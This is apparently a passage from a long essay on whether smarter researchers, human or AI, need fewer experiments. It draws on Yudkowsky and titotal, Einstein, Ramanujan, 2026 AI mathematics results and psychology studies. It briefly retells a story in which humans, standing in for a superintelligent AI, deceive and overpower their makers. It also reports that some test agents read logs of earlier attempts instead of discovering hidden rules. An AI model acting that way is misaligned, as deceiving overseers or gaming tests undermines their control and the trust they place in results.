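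Amodei rejects both the idea that superintelligent AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. The limits he lists on what such an AI could do include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

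Most of his examples come from biology, where the speed of cells and animals limits experiments. Intelligence can help more in machine learning, because its experiments are computations and many can run at the same time. The 36 runs of about six hours each in the learning-rate comparison would take about nine days one after another, but about six hours on 36 machines. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the one before. Davidson considers whether such sequences could cap the speed of research, but doubts that the cap is close, since no other science has reached a point where more research effort stopped helping.

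Amodei also expects the limits to loosen over time. Intelligent researchers can invent new instruments, or learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. In a footnote he adds that AI could choose better experiments and learn more from a first round, so that the second can focus on the key questions. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times faster if there were many more talented researchers, but this is an estimate of the yearly rate of discovery, not of how many experiments each one would take.

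In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he expects AI to help build more capable AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. This is plausible for drug trials, which take years however clever the researchers are, but less obvious for machine learning, where a more capable researcher may be able to replace a large training run with a small one.

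## How much can be inferred from very little evidence?

Yudkowsky's best-known argument about learning from little evidence is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story followed by its moral. If researchers now extract only a small fraction of the information in their evidence, more capable ones could learn things from existing experiments that currently require new ones.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people read the changes as bits. After 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks, the flickering stops for ten years, and scientists try to work out what the bits depict. Two theories survive. The message is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that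 change according to fixed rules. When a second picture arrives, its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automaton theories. A third picture forces a major revision of the physics, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look almost exactly as expected. Eventually the humans understand the senders well enough to deceive and overpower them. The story is an analogy in which the humans represent a superintelligent AI and the slow, dim-witted aliens represent its makers.

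Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can infer. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a repeated message adds nothing. But he thinks the limit is far above anything humans achieve. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a purely theoretical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates all the weights on the evidence.

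Yudkowsky then claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might rank Newton's mechanics higher, but it would be directly considering both. He adds that a single frame might be enough to suggest the theory if it showed a bent blade of grass.

Three is the smallest number of frames that can show acceleration. If the apple's positions are x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the frames are Δt apart, then

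x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁ = a·Δt².

At 30 frames a second, ordinary gravity makes a falling apple move about 1.1 centimetres farther between the second and third frames than between the first and second, a difference a webcam can easily detect. So the third frame could show that the apple is speeding up, though not why.

### What a few frames contain

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, attacked the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He reads it more strongly than Yudkowsky worded it. On his reading, three frames would make Newton's theory of gravity highly probable, and one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. He grants that Yudkowsky might only mean inventing the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries nobody has a use for, but thinks the talk of a dominant hypothesis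 implies more.

titotal agrees that the first frames carry a huge amount of information. Two images of a slightly turned apple could reveal that it is a solid object in three dimensions, and a few more could suggest that it falls with constant acceleration. After that, each frame adds less, because it mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed. A sharper camera doesn't help if the extra detail has nothing to do with the question.

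The frames also lack evidence for Newton's theory that all masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall straight down without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move about the width of an atom in ten seconds. He seems to have forgotten to divide the force by the apple's mass, and the correct distance is about a nanometre, roughly ten times as far. But if the webcam shows a metre-wide scene in 1,000 columns of pixels, each pixel covers nearly a million times that distance. A gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder than they attract each other.

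Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. To prefer Newton's explanation, the observer would have to imagine an unseen body about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. Even an observer who guessed that masses attract couldn't tell how the force changes with distance, because under Newton's inverse-square law gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop. titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits, would favour these other theories. He also reveals that the apple and grass pictures in his article are computer graphics, made with programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

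Several readers defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that a few frames may hold megabytes of data, while the basic laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte. But a theory of the video must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which probably takes far more space than the laws. Others argued that an inverse-square force is a natural guess in three-dimensional space. titotal accepted that this guess would be worth considering, but replied that nothing in three frames shows the force varying with distance.

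The best reply is that being easier to compute with doesn't make Newton's theory more likely to be true. Einstein's equations might be no longer than Newton's to a mind as comfortable with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry. titotal conceded that general relativity can look simple to someone who already knows electromagnetism and the evidence about the speed of light, as Einstein did, but an observer with three pictures knows neither.

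### A place on the list, or grounds to choose

Bayes' rule separates the two claims. After some frames, the odds between general relativity (GR) and Newton's theory (N) are

P(GR | frames) / P(N | frames) = [P(GR) / P(N)] × [P(frames | GR) / P(frames | N)].

The first ratio on the right comes from the prior, and the second measures how much better one theory predicts the frames than the other. The two theories make practically the same prediction for a falling apple, so the second ratio is about 1. Suppose general relativity takes 20 more bits to describe than Newton's theory. On Yudkowsky's weighting, it starts about a million times less likely, and stays that way whether there are three frames or three million. If it takes fewer bits, it starts ahead, but that lead comes entirely from the prior.

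titotal therefore defeats the claim that the frames give grounds to choose general relativity, but not the claim that a powerful mind would have it on its list. The list would be enormous, though. A mind that considers every program of up to 1,000 bits has about 2¹⁰⁰¹ hypotheses to rank. In Yudkowsky's own story, too, ten years of brilliant work on the first picture leave two theories standing, and it takes a second picture to choose between them.

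Even so, a good list of hypotheses can save experiments, because researchers can test where the predictions differ. General relativity predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), twice the Newtonian estimate. Physicists who know both theories need only one good measurement of starlight to choose between them. If they had never thought of general relativity, they might keep studying falling objects on Earth, where the two theories predict almost the same motion.

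Quantum gravity is the unfinished attempt to reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, argues that the field already has sophisticated candidate theories but lacks the experimental evidence to choose between them. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed another, after working extensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the new theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies, and physicists' reactions have been mixed. Even if it holds up mathematically, physicists will still need an observation that distinguishes it from the other candidates.

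### What Einstein had to work with

Einstein is the obvious test case, because he arrived at general relativity without running an experiment. Tom Zahavy retells the story in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), following the account of the historian of science John Norton.

In 1907, Einstein was writing a review of his special theory of relativity, which covers observers moving at constant speed in a straight line. He wanted to extend it to acceleration and gravity. He then had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same.

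The thought explained a fact that experimenters had spent two centuries pinning down. In Newton's physics, an object's inertial mass mᵢ resists acceleration, while its gravitational mass m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. It therefore falls with acceleration

a = (m_g / mᵢ)·g.

All objects fall at the same rate only if their inertial mass and gravitational mass are always in the same proportion. Newton confirmed this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion. In Newton's theory, this proportionality is a coincidence. Einstein made it a principle, and by 1912 he had a theory in which gravity bends light and slows clocks.

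Einstein next needed a mathematics of curved space. Bernhard Riemann had already invented one, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn it. By 1913 Grossmann had found a quantity almost identical to the one in the final theory. They rejected it because a wrong assumption about weak, unchanging fields made them think it failed to reproduce Newton's law for such fields. That year they published a different theory, the *Entwurf* ("sketch"), with ten complicated equations, and Einstein spent two years trying to justify it.

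By the summer of 1915 he knew that the *Entwurf* couldn't account for rotation and gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun slowly shifts, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of the shift per century unexplained. Astronomers had known this for decades and suspected an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. On 18 November 1915, Einstein announced that his revised equations gave the right answer. A week later he presented the final version. In modern textbooks, the extra shift per orbit is

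Δφ = 6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²],

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a and e describe the size and shape of the orbit, and c is the speed of light. Scientists had already measured all of these. For Mercury, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, and about 415 orbits a century bring the total to 43 arcseconds. As Science 2.0 stresses, Einstein had nothing to adjust to make the number fit. It was still an explanation of a known result. Physicists wanted a prediction as well, and the eclipse observations of 1919 tested one.

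A better theorist could have avoided the two-year detour, since Grossmann's candidate was rejected because of a mistake in reasoning. That would have saved Einstein years but no experiments, because the ones he relied on were already done. He used Mercury's orbit twice, first against the *Entwurf* and then in favour of its replacement. More than one theory could also explain the existing data. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink just enough to hide the effect. Einstein later explained the same result with special relativity.

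### Could a machine have found it?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history to argue against a popular theory of creativity, which holds that scientists discover laws by looking for the shortest description of everything observed, a process called compression. Zahavy objects that in 1907 there was almost nothing left to compress. The errors in Newton's theory were tiny, and adding one planet would have removed the only known anomaly. A program that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have gained little from a new account of space and time. General relativity is elegant in hindsight, but reaching it meant working through theories more complicated than Newton's.

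He grants that a language model might derive the theory from Einstein's starting assumptions, and might even identify the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and the physics of fields. But he thinks today's models can't come up with the assumptions. In his view, Einstein found them by imagining physical sensations, such as the feeling of standing in an accelerating lift, and an AI would need a simulated world to act in before it could do the same.

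The argument about sensation is weaker than the one about compression, because Einstein's recollections show how he thought, not how every discoverer must think. But the compression argument has a weakness too, because a program that tried to shorten the description of all physics, rather than of planetary orbits alone, would have been rewarded for removing the clash between gravity and electromagnetism. Zahavy's example also gives some support to the view that better researchers need few experiments, since the breakthrough came from rethinking old results.

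Recent models fit his account of what machines do well. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, according to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), but the problems tested known methods. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a more original result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. One OpenAI model proposed an answer and another proved it in 12 hours. But the physicists had chosen the question, picking one they could state clearly.

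In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose testing whether an AI can reach a theory equivalent to a great discovery. A committee would give the AI everything known before the discovery, along with the questions that puzzled scientists at the time. Historians would check that the wording of the questions didn't hint at the answer. The AI could also request experiments, and a human team would supply the results if the experiment was possible at the time and didn't cost far more than the original discovery had required. Benrimoh and colleagues don't suggest scoring an AI by how few experiments it requests, but a committee that did so could compare researchers of different ability on the same discovery, which is close to measuring whether the better ones need less evidence.

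Developers have begun building models suited to such a test. AI Productivity describes how one developer, Hla, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on some 2,600 old physics texts. Hla then showed it observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that was also trained with reinforcement learning on such puzzles, including the way light knocks electrons out of metal. That version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. Berecki, in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, reports that attempts to get models trained only on text from before a cutoff date to discover relativity and quantum physics have failed.

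These failures are weak evidence about more capable researchers, because the models are small and old text is scarce. Hla trained models on fewer than seven tokens of general text per parameter. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, but its texts run to 1930, which is too late for a fair test on relativity. Any partial success would also be hard to interpret, because Hla's models were given the puzzling observations, whereas Einstein had to decide which facts were puzzling.

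A cutoff date is also hard to enforce. According to the model page *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so the project trained a cleaner one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces a check for such leaks that uses questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cutoff, later text has probably slipped into its training data. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, shows the opposite problem, which is too little text about the years before the cutoff. The probability the model assigns to descriptions of historical events starts to fall for events well before 1840, partly because court historians didn't compile the chronicles of the last two decades before the cutoff until 1856. A model with a 1915 cutoff might similarly have the least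 information about the years just before the discovery, when the relevant clues were fresh.

Researchers can avoid both problems by testing AI agents on invented laws. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, puts agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules that appear in no book, so the agents must find them by experiment. In early runs, though, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules.

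### From gravity to training runs

Einstein could learn so much from old data because gravity works the same way everywhere. The same law applies to a pendulum in Newton's study and a planet near the Sun, so measuring either one provides evidence about both. Regularities in machine learning hold over a narrower range of conditions. Bergsma and colleagues' learning-rate schedule did worse than the old one in very short training runs but better in longer ones, and a new architecture or dataset can change the result again.

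Astronomers also published their measurements for anyone to use, while AI companies keep most runs private and researchers seldom write up failures. Even a record of every run may lack the measurement that turns out to matter. An AI researcher inside a large company would have far more data to reinterpret than an outsider, but only on the kinds of model the company had already trained.

In other ways machine learning is easier than physics. titotal's main lesson is that scientists must isolate what they want to measure. To measure the gravitational pull between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. A machine learning researcher can change one line of code, keep the same random seed and run the program again. Researchers also know the basic rules, because people wrote them, but they don't know what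 those rules produce over billions of steps. Zahavy limits his argument about physical intuition to the physical sciences.

A researcher with two good theories of training could often find a small run for which the theories predict different results. But if the theories' predictions differ only for large models, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule stays at 1, meaning the evidence favors neither theory, until somebody trains a large model.

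## Would insight like Ramanujan's work in machine learning?

Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) is the usual example of someone who reached correct results without the standard steps. He taught himself mathematics in southern India, largely from a book that listed 6,165 theorems with very brief proofs, and filled notebooks with his own formulas. In January 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, he sent pages of results without proofs to G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Cambridge. A few of them baffled Hardy, who recalls in *Ramanujan* (1940) deciding that they had to be true because nobody could have had the imagination to invent them. According to Ramanujan's Indian biographers, he said a goddess gave him formulas in dreams.

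An AI researcher who could see the best training recipe in this way would hardly need experiments. But Hardy, who worked with Ramanujan almost daily for several years, rejected the mystical story. He says Ramanujan relied on numerical examples far more than most modern mathematicians, and had an exceptional memory and great patience for calculation.

### Patterns in a table

A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring their order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The partition function p(n) counts the partitions of n, so p(4) = 5. It grows quickly, and p(200) is 3,972,999,029,388.

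Percy MacMahon worked out p(n) by hand up to n = 200. Ramanujan noticed that every fifth value in MacMahon's table, starting with p(4) = 5, p(9) = 30 and p(14) = 135, is a multiple of 5. The table has 40 such values. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of being a multiple of 5, the chance that all 40 would be is about 10⁻²⁸.

Ramanujan then proved that p(5n+4) is always a multiple of 5. Let D stand for the infinite product (1 − x)(1 − x²)(1 − x³)…. Leonhard Euler had shown that

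1/D = p(0) + p(1)x + p(2)x² + …

Ramanujan started with xD⁴, which older identities by Euler and Carl Jacobi turn into a double sum. Each term has coefficient b or −b, and its exponent is a multiple of 5 only when 2a² + b² is, where a and b are whole numbers. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, 2 or 3 for 2a², and 0, 1 or 4 for b². Of the nine combinations, only 0 and 0 add up to a multiple of 5, so whenever the exponent is a multiple of 5, the coefficient is too. Dividing xD⁴ by D⁵ gives x/D, whose coefficients are the partition numbers. This preserves the pattern because 1/D⁵ differs from a series in powers of x⁵ only by multiples of 5, so checking nine cases proves the pattern for infinitely many partition numbers.

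He also found patterns for 7 and 11, and conjectured that similar ones hold for every product of powers of 5, 7 and 11. For 7³, or 343, the first number the conjecture covers is n = 243, which was beyond the end of MacMahon's table, so Ramanujan had no data to check it. When Hansraj Gupta extended the table, p(243) turned out not to be a multiple of 343, so the conjecture was false.

Ramanujan and Hardy also worked out how fast p(n) grows. Their approximation is

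p(n) ≈ e^(π√(2n/3)) / (4n√3).

At n = 200 the formula gives about 4.10 trillion, roughly 3% too high. They also derived a more accurate series, whose first term misses p(200) by about 36,000. They expected the full series to get all but the last one or two digits right, but eight terms came within 0.004 of MacMahon's number. This agreement with MacMahon's calculation led them to ask whether the series could give p(n) exactly, and they proved that it can. For large n, a number of terms proportional to √n brings the error below one half, and since p(n) is a whole number, rounding gives the exact value.

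Hardy and Ramanujan's work on partitions grew out of a mistake in Ramanujan's first letter to Hardy. The letter gave a formula for the coefficient of xⁿ in 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …), which was supposed to be exact after rounding to the nearest whole number. Direct calculation shows that it works for every n from 1 to 19, but at n = 20 it gives 7,337 instead of 7,336. Hardy calls this one of the most fruitful false statements Ramanujan ever made.

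### Wrong about primes

Ramanujan was much less successful with prime numbers. He told Hardy that he could calculate the number of primes up to 100 million, usually with no error and sometimes with an error of 1 or 2. But his formula is off by 88 at 10 million and by 228 at 90 million. The only checks he reported were at 50, 300 and 1,000, where it was off by 0.2 or less.

The cause lies in the zeta function,

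ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. Each complex value at which it equals zero adds an oscillating term to the count of primes, and the oscillations grow as the numbers get larger. In Hardy's obituary notice *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), he explains that Ramanujan's theory was what the theory of primes might be if these complex zeros didn't exist. Ramanujan later showed Hardy his attempted proof, which contained a similar mistake. He had assumed that a certain sum behaves like the corresponding integral, but the sum has small oscillations that the integral lacks.

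Ramanujan might not have discovered his mistake even with more data. Carl Friedrich Gauss and others thought it very likely that another approximation to the number of primes, the logarithmic integral, is always too high. Every count available to Hardy, up to a billion, was consistent with this. But J. E. Littlewood, Hardy's colleague at Cambridge, proved that the approximation is sometimes too low, at numbers so large that Hardy doubted anyone would ever identify an example.

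### Exact answers and cheap checks

Ramanujan's insight depended on plentiful exact examples, and partition numbers are cheap to calculate. Euler's work gives each one from those before it:

p(n) = p(n−1) + p(n−2) − p(n−5) − p(n−7) + …

The whole table up to 200 takes about 2,900 additions and subtractions. Training even a 111-million-parameter language model takes more than 10¹⁸ operations and produces only one example of what training does.

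Machine learning results are also noisy. If a new recipe improves the score by one standard deviation of the scores across seeds, a researcher needs about eight runs of each recipe before the measured difference is twice its standard error. An effect half as large takes 32 runs of each. Some measurements, such as the losses in the learning-rate comparison, are much less noisy, but none is as exact as a partition number.

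The Ramanujan Machine, a software project at the Technion in Israel, shows how much can be done with exact numbers. Its programs try huge numbers of continued fractions and compare their values with constants such as e and π. A match to many digits becomes a conjecture for mathematicians to prove. One of its discoveries is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

Searching for formulas by computer takes very little insight, but it requires precise targets. If a program tries a billion unrelated formulas and requires 50 matching digits, the expected number of accidental matches is about 10⁻⁴¹, so any match is almost certainly not a coincidence. If the target is a measured loss that is reliable to only three digits, the same search would produce about a million accidental matches.

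Partition numbers also never change, so Ramanujan could use what he learned about them for the rest of his life, but lessons about training can stop applying when the model or dataset changes.

The biggest difference from machine learning may be that partition numbers follow compact rules. One product describes every partition number, and nine cases prove the pattern for multiples of 5. A language model's behaviour depends partly on billions or trillions of tokens of text that people wrote for other reasons. There may be no short formula for how much a given collection of web pages will improve a model's answers to chemistry questions.

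### Would the insight transfer?

Insight like Ramanujan's might work in machine learning because neural networks are mathematical objects too. Researchers choose the equations for training, and the results can follow simple curves, such as scaling laws. Bergsma and colleagues used a partial theory to skip some runs, and deep learning theory has replaced some searches for good settings. A mathematician like Ramanujan might recognise many more of these regularities.

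It would also have to meet a lower standard of accuracy, and machine learning researchers don't need a proof before they use a formula. Ramanujan's error of 88 primes at 10 million is only about 0.013% of the true count. Hardy was right to call his work on primes a failure, because Ramanujan had claimed far more and his proof was wrong. But a formula that predicted a model's loss that accurately would easily distinguish the two learning-rate schedules, whose losses differed by 0.77%.

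Researchers still need to know where a rule stops working. Ramanujan's prime formula looked almost perfect up to 1,000, and his conjecture about partitions failed beyond the end of the table he used. A rule learned from small models could fail in a large one in the same way. Number theorists can discover such failures by proof, as Littlewood did. Machine learning researchers rarely have a proof that covers a realistic model, so they have to train a larger one to find out.

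There also isn't always a useful shortcut to understanding a mathematical object. Insight like Ramanujan's therefore seems most likely to help where the equations matter more than the details of the data, such as in choosing how settings should change as a model grows. It should help less in choosing training text. Researchers would probably still need experiments in both cases to suggest patterns and expose mistakes.

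### What AI mathematicians can tell us

AI systems became much better at research mathematics during 2026, which offers a partial test of whether mathematical ability carries over to machine learning. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's February trial of an unreleased model on ten research-level problems. At least five of the proofs were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that by August an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced ten new results on problems open for at least a decade, for roughly $2,000 in compute. In September, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, according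 to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased, unnamed model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants people to treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until outsiders can test the model.

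If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so this figure isn't a success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those would show how often the model's ideas work, which matters for judging insight because a researcher who succeeds once in ten attempts can still have a long list of successes.

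The proofs also needed checking. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because of a sign error, along with two related ones, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Even a Lean check can leave some doubt. A Cambridge team found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says the mismatch is probably not fatal, since the Lean code seems to contain a valid solution of its own.

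These successes may owe more to patience than to sudden insight. The key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and Scientific American attributes that step to a superhuman patience for assembling pieces. One of the mathematicians whose earlier work it used still called the result creative. Ramanujan's methods also included a great deal of patient calculation, so his work may differ less from these results than it seems to.

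Astra is much less impressive at predicting how experiments will turn out. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, its predictions explained only 38% of the variance in the results of machine learning ideas. Its typical error was only about 21% smaller than if it had predicted the average result every time, because √(1 − 0.38) is about 0.79.

The gap is evidence that a model can be excellent at mathematics without being excellent at predicting training runs. It doesn't show how large the difference in skill is, because one percentage is the share of problems solved and the other measures how closely predictions track the variation in results. Some of that variation may be noise. If random differences between runs caused a quarter of the variance, even a perfect predictor could explain only 75%, and Astra would already explain about half of what is predictable.

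Experimental results are also hard to predict because researchers tend to test ideas whose results they can't already guess. A short description of an idea may leave out a detail of the code or data that decides the result. A mathematics problem usually states everything the solver needs, and a model can calculate small cases or check a proof before it answers. It doesn't get that feedback when it predicts a training run without running anything.

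Astra may also have had far less practice with the results of training runs than with mathematics. Developers can train models on large numbers of mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, whereas most results of training runs are unpublished. If lack of practice is the main reason for the gap, training models on many more experimental results should narrow it, but this will help much less if the results depend mostly on noise or unrecorded details.

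## How do expert scientists and novices differ in their use of experiments?

Psychologists have counted how many experiments people with different levels of skill run on the same problem. These counts are better evidence than Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of AI researchers, which collected guesses. But most of the studies are small, and none involves machine learning.

### The unknown key

In the best-known task, from Klahr and Dunbar's *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), people learned to use an electronic device and then tried to discover how an unfamiliar function worked. *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) reports the same research and extends it to children.

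The device was BigTrak, a toy tank about 30 centimetres long with a keypad on top. A user could enter up to sixteen commands, such as moving forward, turning or firing a toy cannon, and the tank performed them in order. Twenty students at Carnegie Mellon University learned to use every key except one marked RPT. They knew only that it meant "repeat", that it took a number, and that a program could contain it only once. They had 45 minutes to find out how the RPT key worked.

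The number after *RPT* set how many of the preceding commands the tank would repeat, and the tank repeated them only once. After *forward, turn, fire, RPT 2*, it turned and fired again. Seventeen of the students first guessed that the number set how many times the tank would repeat something. The students ran 15.2 experiments on average, and 19 of them worked out the rule.

Klahr and Dunbar describe this as a search in two spaces. The *hypothesis space* contains the possible rules, and the *experiment space* contains the programs a student could run. Each search can guide the other. A student with a hypothesis can choose a program to test it, while a student without one can run programs and look for a pattern. A student can change their mind about whether the tank repeats one command or all of them and still keep the same *frame*, or basic idea of what the number does. The student needs a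 new frame to realise that the number selects commands instead of counting repetitions. A researcher who compares learning-rate schedules also stays within one frame. Bergsma and colleagues moved to a new frame when they suspected that the number format was spoiling their comparison.

The students' common guesses amounted to eight rules. A program with four different commands, then RPT 3, then two more commands would make the tank behave differently under each rule. A student who had thought of all eight could therefore have identified the right one with this single experiment, which provides up to 3 bits of information. A program with one command followed by RPT 1 provides almost none, because nearly every rule predicts the same behaviour.

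Dunbar and Klahr call 13 of the students *experimenters*, because they found the right frame by noticing a pattern in the results of an informative program. The other seven, the *theorists*, found it by reasoning about what they had already seen. Theorists ran 9.3 experiments on average, and experimenters ran 18.4. More than half the difference came from programs that experimenters ran without stating a hypothesis.

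This twofold gap probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because Dunbar and Klahr sorted the students by how they had solved the problem. About 17% of the students' programs were of the most informative kind. If each program had a 17% chance of being that kind, a student who ran 18 programs would almost certainly run at least one of them, and might learn the rule from it before reasoning it out. A slow theorist could therefore easily be classed as an experimenter. All the students also had the same training on the toy, so the study doesn't compare experts with novices.

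A follow-up study gives better evidence that thinking can replace experiments. Dunbar and Klahr asked ten other students to list every way the key might work before they ran anything. Five listed the correct rule, and the other five discovered it only after they ran an informative program. All ten solved the problem, after only 5.7 experiments on average. The researchers had also told these students that other people had proposed a wide variety of rules. This hint may account for some of the reduction, since it could make anyone doubt an obvious first guess.

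### Fewer experiments and worse answers

Running few experiments isn't in itself a sign of skill. Dunbar and Klahr also gave the task to 22 children aged 8 to 11, all of whom had taken 45 hours of programming lessons. The children ran fewer experiments than the adults in the original study, but only two found the rule. Fourteen, including those two, were certain they had found it.

| Group | People | Experiments per person | Found the rule |
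|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20 | 15.2 | 19 |
| Adults who listed hypotheses first | 10 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Children | 22 | 10.9 | 2 |

The children's choice of experiments explains only part of their failure. The least informative programs made up 30% of their experiments, against 15% of the adults', but the share of the most informative ones was the same in both groups, about two programs per child. The 20 children who failed never gave up the idea that the number counted repetitions. When RPT 2 repeated a program only once, some of them decided that the tank made one repetition fewer than the number, or half as many. They were satisfied with a rule that fitted the latest result, even if it contradicted earlier ones.

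An AI researcher could also look efficient because it stopped early with a confident wrong answer. The number of experiments it ran therefore means little unless someone also checks its conclusion.

People of all ages tend to find the same rules for the key plausible, so in 1993 Klahr, Anne Fay and Dunbar studied the rules of thumb that adults and children use to narrow down their choice of experiments. Scientific training could well improve these rules of thumb, and a later study compared those of professors and students.

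### Experts inside and outside their own field

People remember material better when they spread out their study of it, a pattern known as the spacing effect. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, gave participants two theories of what causes the spacing effect and a computer program that simulated memory experiments. Participants could control six variables, such as the time between study sessions and the type of memory test, and vary up to four of them in one experiment. The participants were four professors who studied memory, six professors from other areas of psychology, and 30 students.

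The memory researchers ran 2.8 experiments on average, the professors from other fields 4.8, and the students about 5.7. All the groups worked for roughly the same time. The gap between the memory researchers and the other professors is suggestive at best, because the study included only ten professors. Schunn and Anderson report a p-value below 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large up to a fifth of the time. The other professors did not run significantly fewer experiments than the students.

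Yet those professors designed much better experiments than the students did. Every professor referred to the theories while designing experiments, compared with 64% of the students with higher mathematics scores and 6% of the rest. About a third of the students made basic mistakes that no professor made, such as comparing two values too close together to show a difference. More than a third relied on opinion alone to justify a conclusion about at least one theory.

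The memory researchers had the same general skills, but they also knew which variables were likely to matter. For instance, they were more likely to vary the type of memory test because they knew many results depend on it. All four correctly rejected one of the two theories, while far fewer of the others did. The study suggests that knowledge of the field reduces the number of experiments more than general skill at designing them does. The students' mathematical ability made almost no difference to how many experiments they ran.

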